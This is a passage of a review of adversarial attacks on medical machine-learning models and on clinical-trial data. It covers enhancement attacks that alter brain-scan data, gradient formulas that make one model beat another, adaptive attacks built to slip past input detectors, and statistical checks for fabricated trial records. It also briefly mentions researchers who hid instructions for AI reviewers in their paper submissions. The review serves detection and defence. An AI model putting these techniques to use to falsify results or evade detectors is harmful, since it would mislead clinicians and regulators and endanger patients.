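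Accuracy rose from 50% to 99% for all three types of model the team tested, while the altered data still correlated at 0.99 with the originals. Data altered for one type of model also raised the accuracy of the other two. In a second dataset of 1,126 young people, a logistic model's accuracy in predicting self-reported sex rose from 79% to 100%.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many measurements to change. Suppose two equally large groups do not differ on $d$ independent standardised measurements, and someone then moves each measurement by $\delta$ standard deviations, in opposite directions for the two groups. The best possible classifier can then tell the groups apart with an accuracy of $\Phi(\delta\sqrt{d})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. With 35,778 measurements, a $\delta$ of only 0.012 is enough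 for 99% accuracy. With 15 covariates, $\delta$ has to be 0.6, which for blood pressure would mean moving every patient by about 12 mmHg. The danger is therefore much greater for trials that collect scans or genetic data than for those with only an ordinary table of covariates.

Rosenblatt's team also altered data to make one method beat another. Let $g_1$ be the direction that most helps the favoured model and $g_2$ the direction that most helps its rival. The attack removes from $g_1$ the part that it shares with $g_2$:

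$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{g_2\cdot g_2}\,g_2 .$$

Moving the data along $g_1'$ helps the favoured model and, at first, does nothing for the rival. The rival can still learn some of the new pattern during retraining, so the attack has an optional term to hold the rival back. In the attack's most successful case, a simple neural network beat logistic regression by 17 percentage points on the altered data, although the two had performed equally well on the original data. The team also produced opposite results from the same scans. In one version of the data, a specialised brain-imaging network beat the simple one by 85% to 52%, and in another, the simple one won by 99% to 80%.

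### Why misconduct fits better than intrusion

A researcher is better placed to change a trial's result than an outsider, who has to break in, learn how the analysis works and often discover who received which treatment. The researcher already has the data, the labels and the code, and can benefit directly if an accurate model brings a publication, a grant or investors. Sharing data and code, the usual remedy for doubtful results, does not expose an enhancement attack, because anyone who downloads the altered file and tests a model on people held out from training will get the same false result. *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, found that such changes did not affect other analyses of the data, so colleagues who use the file for another purpose might not notice them either.

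In drug development, the obvious use of altered data would be to make a model seem able to predict who will benefit from a drug. None of the 17 methods tested on the two stroke trials could predict this for patients held out from training. An enhancement attack could make such a failure look like success. Holding out a third of the patients would not reveal the attack, because their records would contain the planted pattern too. A second trial, run by people with no stake in the model, probably would reveal it.

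Rosenblatt and colleagues altered numbers already computed from the scans, and they acknowledge that the attack might be less effective on raw scans. They suggest that enhancement could become a major issue "if it is not already", but they give no example of it happening. Suspiciously high accuracy can also result from an honest mistake, so it does not prove misconduct. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) studied one such mistake, in which information about the test patients gets into the model's training.

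### Can a hospital trust its own staff?

Petersen and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks are of little concern where only authorised staff use a model in a protected setting, though they make an exception for models that people use at home or remotely. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) supports this argument by criticising one proposed attack in detail, in which hospital staff deceive a model that looks for improper access to patients' records. Doctors and nurses would not normally have access to that model, and sending it many test queries would look suspicious. The attacker would also need to know what is in the hospital's access logs. A staff member working seven days a week would see 140 access requests and have to work out another 24,649.

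This is a good reply to the assumption that every insider is a white-box attacker, but it is weaker for trials, where the people with most to gain, such as coordinators and the sponsor's statisticians, are often the authorised users. Authorisation also doesn't ensure good conduct. IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026) reports that British hospital trusts have investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred 409 to the regulator, though these were failures to protect data rather than attempts to mislead a model.

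### Attack or workaround?

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that the *Science* article treats doctors as suspects. A workaround is the opposite of an adversarial example, because it changes an input so that a model that would have been wrong gives the right answer. When nobody knows the right answer, it is impossible to tell the two apart. In one of Finlayson and colleagues' own examples, a doctor is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller, but an insurer's risk model would refuse it, so the doctor types phrases chosen to secure approval. Whether this is an attack depends on whether the doctor is right about the patient.

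Slee also criticises their proposal to store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture so that investigators can detect later changes. Slee argues that this would leave doctors less room for judgement and protect insurers, whose own attempts to manipulate the system get little attention. The criticism about lack of attention to insurers is fair to the 2019 article, but the 2018 paper did consider an insurer that adds noise to photographs of mildly diseased eyes to avoid paying for surgery.

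Slee's argument is persuasive for ordinary care, but a trial is meant to find out whether doctors' confidence in a treatment is justified. In the hernia trial, the clinicians who opened envelopes early may have meant to protect older patients, but they still made the arms unequal. A fingerprint stops only silent changes, so a doctor who disagrees with a model can still record the disagreement and the reason without altering the original data. A single case may be impossible to decide, but a few hundred are easier to judge together. If later biopsies or outcomes agree with the edited answers more often than with the original ones, the edits were mostly workarounds.

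### Is malice the main danger?

Papangelou's team thought that real patients with unlucky combinations of characteristics mattered more than attackers. Petersen and colleagues also focused mainly on changes in the patient population and on models that rely on irrelevant clues, such as a surgeon's pen marks around a mole. They cite work that explains adversarial examples as deliberate exploits of such clues. If so, making the model rely less on them would help against both accidents and attacks.

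Finlayson and colleagues point out that the noise in their images had a near-zero probability of arising by chance, so worst-case errors in scans would almost certainly be deliberate. In a table with a few covariates, though, an unlucky combination of errors can easily occur by accident.

Deliberate changes can shift a trial's average result more than random errors of the same size. If HbA1c readings in an arm of 200 patients have random errors of 0.5 points, the arm's average typically moves by only 0.035 points. Someone who deliberately lowers the reading by 0.5 points in one patient out of five moves the average by 0.1 points.

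### The record up to December 2026

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". Searches of news sites, the web and the medical database PubMed up to December 2026 found no confirmed case since then of an optimised adversarial example used against a deployed clinical model or in a clinical trial. However, none of the searches was specific to trials.

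One unconfirmed claim comes from AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, which describes an attack on a chest X-ray model at a hospital trust in the East of England and gives a confirmation date of May 2026. An intruder supposedly used a compromised account to add the same faint pattern to between 340 and 400 images over about six weeks, changing no pixel by more than 4 levels out of 255. The aim was to make the model miss disease, but radiologists also reviewed every case the system had flagged.

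AI Security Wire's account names no author, trust, vendor or source, and no other outlet or official body appears to have confirmed it. The reported scores are also odd. The pattern was supposedly designed to produce confident "no disease" answers, which would push the model's scores towards 0, but the vendor reportedly noticed scores gathering in the middle of the range. A partly failed attack could do that, but AI Security Wire doesn't say this happened. Without better evidence, the claim should not count as a documented case.

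Other reports are not precedents because they describe a hypothetical attack or a different kind of wrongdoing. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) opens with a case it labels hypothetical, in which an insider slips 250 poisoned images into a training set of a million and the model then misses early lung cancers for years. Healthcare in Europe recounts the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, which shut down computers across the country, but that was ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays. Data theft is also common, and the average healthcare breach costs $6.64 million, according to IBM figures reported in *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (Diaz, 2026). Ransomware and data theft don't involve misleading a model, and neither does inventing patients, which has a documented history in clinical trials.

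The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would leave data that look ordinary and few institutions check for such attacks. It does fit the escalation argument, though, since people have little reason to compute adversarial noise while typing a false number still works.

The closest confirmed example is of researchers who hid instructions to AI reviewers in their own submissions, as AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* (2026) describes. This needs no mathematics, and the researchers were trying to influence the assessment of their papers, not a clinical model or a trial.

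## Can an altered input be detected when it reaches the model?

A hospital or trial can use a detector to check a model's inputs, so that a suspicious scan or record goes to a person before anyone relies on the model's answer. In several laboratory tests, detectors caught more than 90% of altered scans. They did much worse on health records and on vital signs altered within the normal range. The attacks in these tests were not designed to avoid the detector. If attacks are rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms.

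### Distance from ordinary data

A neural network turns each image into a list of internal numbers, or features, from which it computes its answer. An attack can leave an image looking the same to a person, but it has to change these features to change the answer. Some detectors therefore measure how far an input's features lie from those of ordinary training images.

The best-known version uses the Mahalanobis distance. An analyst runs the training images through the network and records the features $h(x)$ at one layer. From these the analyst computes the average $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary together. A new input gets the score

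$$M(x) = \min_c\ \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big),$$

and the detector flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose two features average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9 in ordinary images. An image with the values 2 and 2 scores 4.2. An image with 1 and −1 scores 20, although each value is closer to its average, because two features that normally rise together have moved apart.

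Kernel density detectors compare the input with individual training images instead of an average:

$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x'\in X_k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of training images from the class that the network predicts, $z$ is the network's list of raw scores, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly an image's contribution falls with distance. A low density suggests that the input may have been altered.

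Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested such detectors on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs, using four standard attacks. Kernel density had an AUC above 99% for every combination of image type and attack. On everyday photographs, the same kind of detector often has an AUC below 80% against some of these attacks. A third detector, which measures how crowded the features are around an input, was less consistent, and its AUC fell to 65% for the one-step attack on skin photographs.

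Their explanation is that medical images produce simple features, which occupy a small part of the network's feature space, so even a slight distortion stands out. When they attacked a photograph of a cat, the network's attention moved from the ear to the face, but on medical images it moved from the diseased area to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. The explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from attention maps for a few example images.

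Altered medical images are not always this easy to detect. In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed report that a kernel density detector was only 83–84% accurate on a different collection of chest X-rays. An attacker could make detection harder still by searching for noise that changes the model's answer while keeping the features close to those of ordinary images. Ma and colleagues suggest that attacks concentrated on the diseased area might achieve this.

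### Disagreement after adding noise

Another approach is to disturb the input slightly and run the model again. Blurring an image, rounding its pixel values or adding random noise should hardly change the prediction for a genuine image. An attack depends on a precise pattern of small changes, and disturbing that pattern may change the prediction.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add random noise about three times as large as the strongest attack they tested. They repeat this eight times and take the median change in the prediction. The detector flags the image if that change exceeds

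$$\theta = 2\cdot\mathrm{std}(t),$$

where $t$ is the list of changes that noise causes in unaltered images. Across three networks, four attacks and three kinds of image (chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs), it caught 94.8% of altered images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine ones.

These averages leave out failed attacks and images the model had misread before any attack. Including both lowered the detection rate for one chest X-ray network from about 99% to 86%. Missing a failed attack does little harm, so the lower figure may be too pessimistic.

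A more serious problem is that the iterative attacks stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, which left the altered image just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can push it back. Biggio and Roli pointed out that a real attacker would continue until the model was confident in the wrong answer. An attacker could also search for changes that still work after random noise, as most of the fake heart traces in Han's study did. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among their method's strengths, but they don't report trying to craft one. They acknowledge that the method would work less well against patches.

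### Reconstruction error and unusual explanations

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. If analysts train it only on genuine data, it should rebuild genuine inputs well and unusual ones badly, so a large difference between an input and its rebuilt copy can be a sign that the input was altered. This method misses altered inputs that the network rebuilds as well as genuine ones.

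Watson and Al Moubayed applied this idea to explanations of a model's predictions instead of to the inputs. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. If a patient's predicted risk is 57% and the average is 40%, SHAP might attribute 12 of the extra 17 points to blood pressure, 8 to kidney function and −3 to age. An attack often works by making the model rely on inputs it doesn't usually rely on. In genuine chest X-rays, the pixels that mattered most formed clusters in the chest, but after an attack they were scattered across the image.

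The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of detector on two sets of health records and one set of X-rays.

| Detector | Intensive-care records | Records of basic tests | X-rays, same attack as in training | X-rays, different attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on explanations | 77% | 81% | 99–100% | 46–65% |
| Variational autoencoder (a probabilistic type) trained on genuine explanations | 66% | 53% | 85–88% | 86–88% |
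| Kernel density | 67% | 67% | 83–84% | 66–72% |

With equal numbers of genuine and altered inputs, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifiers were nearly perfect on the attack they had trained on but close to guessing on another, while the autoencoder did equally well on both. The autoencoder was poor at detecting altered health records. The attack on those records changed few entries and avoided conspicuous ones, which left the explanations closer to normal.

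An attacker trying to evade a detector that relies on the model's explanations would look for an input change that alters the answer but not the explanation. Watson and Al Moubayed left testing this kind of attack for future work.

### A classifier trained on attacks

The most direct method is to make altered copies of many images and train a second model to tell them from the originals. This second model can use any trace that the known attacks leave, so it can miss an attack that leaves a different trace.

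Joel, Avesta and colleagues compared five detectors of this kind on the lung, breast and brain scans that the Yale group had attacked in 2021 (*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, 2023). They trained the detectors on one iterative attack and tested them on three. The table gives the accuracy of four of the detectors against projected gradient descent, on a mixture of original and altered scans. In each cell, the number before the arrow is the accuracy at a budget of 0.004, and the number after it is the accuracy at 0.008.

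| Detector | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, a neural network | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 90% → 92% |
| DenseNet, another neural network | 99.7% → 99.8% | 99.9% → 100% | 81% → 94% |
| Logistic regression on DenseNet's features | 94% → 97% | 76% → 84% | 94% → 95% |
| Random forest on DenseNet's features | 91% → 96% | 67% → 79% | 87% → 98% |

The detectors caught larger changes more reliably. Training on smaller changes made a detector better at catching small ones, but below a certain size it could no longer learn to tell altered scans from unaltered ones. Joel and colleagues argue that the changes their detectors miss are also less harmful. Their group's earlier results make this less reassuring, because changes limited to half the smallest budget in the table made the diagnostic models wrong on most scans.

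Studies disagree about how well such detectors handle attacks they weren't trained on. Ma and colleagues found that detectors trained on one attack caught the others perfectly, but Watson and Al Moubayed found that accuracy fell almost to guessing. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Ma's four attacks all limited the largest change to any one pixel. Watson and Al Moubayed used one attack of that type and one that limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the two leave different patterns. Ma's team also trained and tested these detectors on altered versions of the same images, which makes the test easier.

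### Vital signs, heart traces and trial tables

In *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026) inserted false segments into 627 intensive-care recordings that contained both an ECG and a pulse signal from a light sensor on the skin. They tested six detectors trained only on normal recordings, with thresholds set to allow about 10% false alarms.

| Alteration to the pulse signal | Share caught by the six detectors |
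|---|---|
| Sustained change outside the plausible range | 89–98% |
| Sustained change within the plausible range | 38–68% |
| Replay of a genuine segment from another time or patient | 10–20% |

Most of these alterations are false records rather than adversarial examples. Replaying an old segment is hard to detect because every heartbeat in it is real. When the researchers replayed old ECG and pulse segments together, a monitor that requires both signals to agree missed 48% of the alarms it would otherwise have raised in recordings of real emergencies. They conclude that detecting such attacks will probably require information from outside the signal, such as proof of which device sent it and when.

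Hasan, Islam and Hossain (2026), in *DSTAN-Med*, trained a detector on labelled examples of false vital signs. It caught 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points more of them than TranAD, one of the six detectors in the previous test. A filter based on medical limits reduces its false alarms. In one of the paper's descriptions, the filter cancels alarms for readings within those limits, which would help an attacker who keeps false readings plausible. Hasan's team assume this kind of attacker, but they report almost no loss in detection.

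Spliced heart traces seem much easier to catch. Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie (2025), in *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning*, recorded 54 volunteers and replaced parts of one person's trace with parts of another's recorded during the same activity. Their best model correctly classified 99.5% of four-second segments. Each spliced segment contained at least one join, smoothed over only a few readings, and the model may have learned to find the joins. Replacing an entire segment leaves no join inside it, so the team treated that as a separate problem of checking whose heart produced the trace. Neighbouring segments also overlapped by 30%, which made the test easier unless each volunteer's data stayed entirely in either the training set or the test set.

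Small alterations are hard to detect in an ordinary trial table because it has few covariates. With 15 independent standardised covariates, the Mahalanobis score of a genuine patient averages 15, with a standard deviation of 5.5. Moving every covariate by 0.15 standard deviations, as in the attack on the three-covariate risk model, adds about 0.3 to the score, which is too little to notice. In an input with 150,000 independent values, the same shift would add about 3,400, or six standard deviations. Real pixels are not independent, but the comparison suggests why detectors do better on scans, even though the larger number of inputs also makes attacks more powerful.

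### Can radiologists spot an altered image?

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* altered the medical content of mammograms rather than adding faint noise. It used a generative network to add signs of cancer to normal images and remove them from images showing cancer. The alterations changed a diagnostic model's classification of 251 (69%) of the 363 images it had originally classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer changed the classification of 42 of 44 images, and adding them changed it for 209 of 319.

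Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at a set of images, half of them altered, without knowing the proportion. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of original and altered images, with the differences displayed, before taking a second test on new images. The arrows show results before and after this training.

| Reader's experience | Altered images spotted | Real images recognised as real |
|---|---|---|
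| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly benefited from the training. The reader with 13 years' experience spotted more fakes but also rejected more real images, by about the same amount, which suggests the reader had become more suspicious rather than more skilled. All five readers were looking for fakes, which a radiologist in a busy clinic would have little reason to do.

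A radiologist may not see faint adversarial noise but can still read the scan correctly. If the model reports no tumour and the radiologist sees one, comparing the two readings reveals the error, even if nobody discovers its cause. This works only if the radiologist reads the scan without relying on the model.

### An attacker who knows the detector

An adaptive attacker looks for an input that misleads the model and also passes the detector:

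$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x+\delta)\le c,$$

where $D$ is the detector's score and $c$ its threshold. For the detectors above, $D$ could be the Mahalanobis distance, the reconstruction error or the change in the prediction after noise.

Attackers who adapt to the detector have defeated many published detectors, and *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2020) reports that most defences fail against some attack. A detector tested only on attacks that were not designed to evade it has therefore not been shown to resist an attacker who adapts to it. This applies to all the medical detectors above, including those with near-perfect scores.

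Such detectors may still be useful, because an attacker who must also evade them has fewer usable changes and might have none within the budget. Only a search that includes this constraint can test whether any remain. Hasan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the detector's design, which is reasonable for many outside intruders but less so for insiders who can obtain the software and practise on it.

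### Why most alarms would be false

If a share $\pi$ of inputs are altered, and a detector flags a share $s$ of altered inputs and a share $f$ of genuine ones, the probability that an alarm is true is

$$P(\text{altered}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)} .$$

Suppose one input in 10,000 is altered, and a detector catches 95% of altered inputs but wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. Among a million inputs, 100 are altered, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 genuine inputs, so 95 of its 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2%, are correct.

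The table shows the same calculation for two of the detectors above. The false-alarm rate for spliced heart traces follows from the precision and recall that Deshpande and colleagues report for their best model.

| Detector | Altered inputs caught | Genuine inputs flagged | True alarms if 1 in 10,000 is altered | True alarms if 1 in 100 is altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 5% | 0.2% | 16% |
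| Added noise, medical images | 94.8% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 24% |
| Spliced heart traces | 99.4% | 0.5% | 2% | 66% |

In the heart-trace study, half the segments were altered, so more than 99% of the detector's alarms were true. If only one segment in 10,000 were altered, 98% of its alarms would be false. Nobody knows how often clinical data are altered in this way, and one in 10,000 may well be too high an estimate.

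For half the alarms to be true at that rate, a detector could flag only about one genuine input in 10,000. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ genuine inputs, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, so confirming a rate that low would take some 30,000 genuine inputs. Ma's test set of skin photographs contained 107 originals, so even with no false alarms, the true rate could have been nearly 3%.

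### What to do with an alarm

In a clinic, staff should never ignore an abnormal reading because a detector flags it as altered. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins trained a classifier to sort unusual signals into medical emergencies, sensor faults and attacks. It recognised attacks well, but it labelled 71 of 92 segments from real emergencies as attacks and 19 as faults. Training it on more examples of emergencies helped only a little. Staff should therefore check the patient first, then repeat the measurement if they can, and not use the model's answer until a doctor has read the data independently.

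The next step is to compare the flagged file with the copy on the scanner or monitor that produced it. If they differ, the file changed on the way to the model. If they match, the alarm was probably false, although someone could have altered the data before the device stored it. Rerunning the model on the same file would not help, because any alteration would still be there.

False alarms are easier to manage in a trial than in a hospital. A trial with 300 patients and four scans each has 1,200 scans, so a false-alarm rate of 3% would produce about 36 false alarms over the whole study. A hospital that takes 1,000 scans a day would have about 30 daily, and staff would probably soon stop taking alarms seriously. Several alarms from one site deserve more attention than the same number spread across many sites, but a new scanner could also cause them.

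A trial should not simply delete flagged data. In the Durham study, X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts made up 29% of the images but 40% of the autoencoder detectors' errors, so false alarms may be more common among sicker patients. Suppose a cancer drug works, and a detector wrongly flags scans of large tumours more often than other scans. Deleting the flagged scans would remove more bad outcomes from the control arm than from the treatment arm, making the drug look less effective than it is.

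The protocol should therefore state in advance who investigates an alarm and what evidence justifies excluding a scan. That person should not know which treatment the patient received. If the original file is missing and it remains unclear whether the scan was altered, the investigators can report the result with and without the scan.

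## Can manipulated records be found in a trial's dataset?

A detector for single inputs judges one scan or record at a time, but a trial's statisticians can search the whole dataset for patterns that no single record would reveal. For example, a systolic pressure of 132 in 15 consecutive patients would be suspicious, even though each reading is unremarkable. Checks of this kind have exposed some of the largest frauds in medical research. However, they were designed mostly to catch wholesale invention and careless errors, and there is little evidence on whether they would catch someone who altered a few well-chosen records.

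### Comparing sites with one another

In central statistical monitoring, staff at the trial's coordinating office test the accumulated data from every site, instead of relying on visits. All sites follow the same protocol, so their data should look alike apart from chance and real differences between their patients. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, wrote programs for many of these checks:

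| Check | Possible sign of invention | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Last digits | Some digits turn up too often | Staff round what they read on a dial |
| Variation | Patients are too alike | The site treats an unusually uniform group |
| Correlations | Height and weight are unrelated | Someone mixed up pounds and kilograms |
| Repeated rows | Two patients share every value | Staff entered one patient twice |
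| Dates | Visits fall on public holidays | The clinic was open |

The digit check is easy to do by hand. If a device measures blood pressure to the nearest 1 mmHg, each last digit should turn up about equally often, so 200 readings should contain about 20 of each. Suppose one site's readings end like this:

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
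| Readings | 38 | 14 | 19 | 15 | 18 | 31 | 17 | 13 | 21 | 14 |

The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts $O_d$ and the expected 20, and divides by 20:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{d=0}^{9}\frac{(O_d-20)^2}{20} = \frac{606}{20} = 30.3 .$$

If all ten final digits are equally likely, chance produces a chi-squared value above 16.9 only 5% of the time, and one above 30.3 about 4 times in 10,000. This site has too many 0s and 5s. Somebody may have invented the readings, but a nurse who rounds would produce the same pattern, so analysts should compare the site with others that use the same device. The check can't reliably detect small deliberate edits. If someone lowers 20 genuine readings by 3 mmHg, a final 7 becomes a 4 and a final 2 becomes a 9, and the digits stay about as evenly spread as before.

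Variation in the data tends to reveal falsification better than averages or outliers do. Applied Clinical Trials' *Detecting Fraud in Clinical Trials Using Statistical Data Monitoring* explains that people who falsify data usually avoid outliers and produce plausible averages, but struggle to imitate how much data vary between patients and from one visit to the next.

Statistical software flagged a fraudulent centre in ESPS2, a stroke-prevention trial that ran from 1989 to 1995. The centre, one of 60, had enrolled 438 of the trial's 7,040 patients. Most of the 438 were real patients who never received the trial drugs. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) describes a reanalysis of the data by an analyst who was not told which centre was fraudulent or what it had done. The software ran 838 tests per centre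 and combined the results into one P value for each centre. It flagged five centres and ranked the fraudulent one second, with P = 0.00007. Blood pressure and laboratory results varied too little at that centre, and its staff had reported no minor side effects.

The top-ranked centre had simply enrolled older and sicker patients. The other three had P values of about 0.03, and among 60 honest centres about three would fall below 0.05 by chance. When the team limited the data to earlier dates, the software could flag the fraudulent centre by May 1991, about a year before the trial's own staff had it assessed. Several team members work for CluePoints, which provides this kind of monitoring. The team acknowledges that using an already cleaned database may have made detection easier.

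### Experiments with planted data

Planting false data gives researchers a fairer test, because they know which records are false. In *Using statistical techniques to detect fraud* (O'Kelly, 2004), three physicians made up scores on a depression scale. The analysis found one of the three fabricated sites and wrongly flagged one of 19 genuine ones, according to *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021), a review of 30 reports on such methods.

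In a larger experiment, researchers planted data that clinicians had invented for 43 patients at 7 of the 178 sites in a lung-disease trial. With the full dataset, the analysts found six of the seven sites but also flagged 39 others, so only 13% of the flagged sites had planted data. With a smaller part of the data, they found three of the seven and raised eight false alarms. False alarms can be much rarer. Cragg and colleagues report that another method flagged only 2 of 180 sites in a trial with no known fraud.

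A site that triggers no warning may still have problems. In the one controlled study in Cragg and colleagues' review, monitors visited 42 sites that had crossed preset warning thresholds and 42 that had not. They found serious problems at 37 of the flagged sites and 34 of the others. When problems with patients' consent were excluded, 29 flagged sites and 19 others had serious problems. Cragg and colleagues conclude that no method has yet proved reliable enough for wider adoption. Their searches ended in 2018, but a lack of confirmed frauds to test methods on still limits this research.

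### Baseline tables that are too similar or too different

Outsiders usually see only a trial's published tables, but they can find some errors there. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) describes the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 patients give their ages in whole years, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so an average of 45.23 is impossible.

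John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, developed a test for the table that compares the arms before treatment. Random allocation should leave the arms somewhat different, by an amount that statisticians can calculate. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, set out the steps. For each covariate, the analyst uses the reported averages and standard deviations to work out how often chance would leave the arms at least as similar as they are. The analyst then converts each probability into a position $z$ on a bell curve and combines the $k$ covariates:

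$$Z = \frac{z_1+z_2+\dots+z_k}{\sqrt{k}} .$$

Suppose the arms are more alike on each of eight covariates than they would be in 90% of random allocations. This would be unremarkable for a single covariate ($z=-1.28$), but all eight together give $Z=-3.6$, and chance would produce a match this close in only about one trial in 7,000.

That figure assumes independent covariates. If the $z$ values had a correlation of 0.4 with one another, the divisor would rise from 2.8 to 5.5 and the chance would rise to about 3 in 100. That would require a correlation of roughly 0.65 between the covariates themselves, which is realistic for weight and waist size but not for every pair among eight covariates.

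In 2012 Carlisle applied the test to one researcher's trials, and the investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers. Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials* reports that variants of Carlisle's analyses led to the downfall of three of the six scientists with the most retractions. The method is well suited to detecting fabrication by one person over many trials, because small oddities accumulate.

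The method works less well on single trials. Carlisle's *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017) covered 5,087 trials from eight journals. By chance, 10% of trials should fall in the two extreme 5% tails, but 15.2% of unretracted trials and 43% of retracted trials did. A stricter threshold of one in 10,000 picked out only eight of the 72 retracted trials, and seven of them were by the researcher whom the 2012 analysis had exposed.

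Klang and Olsson found a larger excess in 568 trials that entered the PubMed database in February 2022. The arms were suspiciously similar or suspiciously different in 26.2% of the trials, and suspicious differences were more than twice as common as suspicious similarities. They say this indicates problems with randomisation, but their evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. Some papers may have confused the standard deviation with the standard error, and allowing for this lowers the share to 20.6%. Assuming correlations of 0.4 between all covariates lowers it to 17.1%. Suspicious differences were also more common where Klang and Olsson had to estimate averages from medians (24.3%) than where papers reported averages (15.7%), although the two overall distributions did not differ significantly.

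Even an impossible table doesn't show what caused it. Carlisle's test gave a probability below $10^{-21}$ for PREDIMED, a large diet trial whose authors retracted their paper, but Carlisle treats it as an exception to the usual explanation, which is deceit. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025) argues that such tests can show that a publication is unreliable, but only an investigation can establish whether anyone committed fraud.

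### What patient-level records revealed

The journal *Anaesthesia* gave Carlisle access to better evidence. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) examined 526 trials submitted over three years, 153 of which had a spreadsheet of individual patient data. Carlisle called trials with fatal flaws "zombies".

| | With patient records | Without |
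|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| False data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| "Zombie" | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

At first Carlisle requested records only for trials that looked suspicious, which would inflate the first column. From March 2019 the journal routinely requested them from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, and about 43% of the spreadsheets after that date still contained false data. Suspicion about particular trials therefore doesn't explain the figure. The choice of countries may explain part of it, and so may Carlisle's judgment, since Carlisle alone decided what counted as false and knew who had written each paper. The "false" category included wrong calculations and covered incompetence as well as lying, although *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes the 26% as fabricated.

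The baseline test would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data, because their baseline tables were unremarkable, with P above 0.01. Many of the signs were repetitions that appeared only after the data were rearranged. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows, Carlisle found copied blocks by sorting the rows by age, height and weight, but the journal had already published the trial. In another, Carlisle noticed repeated sequences only at the paper's fourth revision. The authors said that a medical student had made the numbers up.

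Reviewers who combine several trials now find the same problems. For *Balloon catheter plus concurrent vaginal misoprostol versus vaginal misoprostol alone* (2026), reviewers requested patient records from 22 trials of ways to induce labour. Only eight trials supplied them, so the reviewers could not check the other 14 this way. They excluded three of the eight, with 604 of the 1,253 patients, mainly because of duplicated data.

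Newer tools try to make judgements about a trial's trustworthiness systematic. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues developed one such tool, INSPECT-SR, which consists of 21 questions. Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* explains that the tool does not require proof of misconduct. To choose the questions, the team tried 72 possible checks on trials in 50 published reviews and found many of the checks hard to understand or apply (*Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, 2025). INSPECT-SR helps a reviewer decide whether to rely on a trial, but most reviewers will still have only the trial's published report.

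### Datasets from language models

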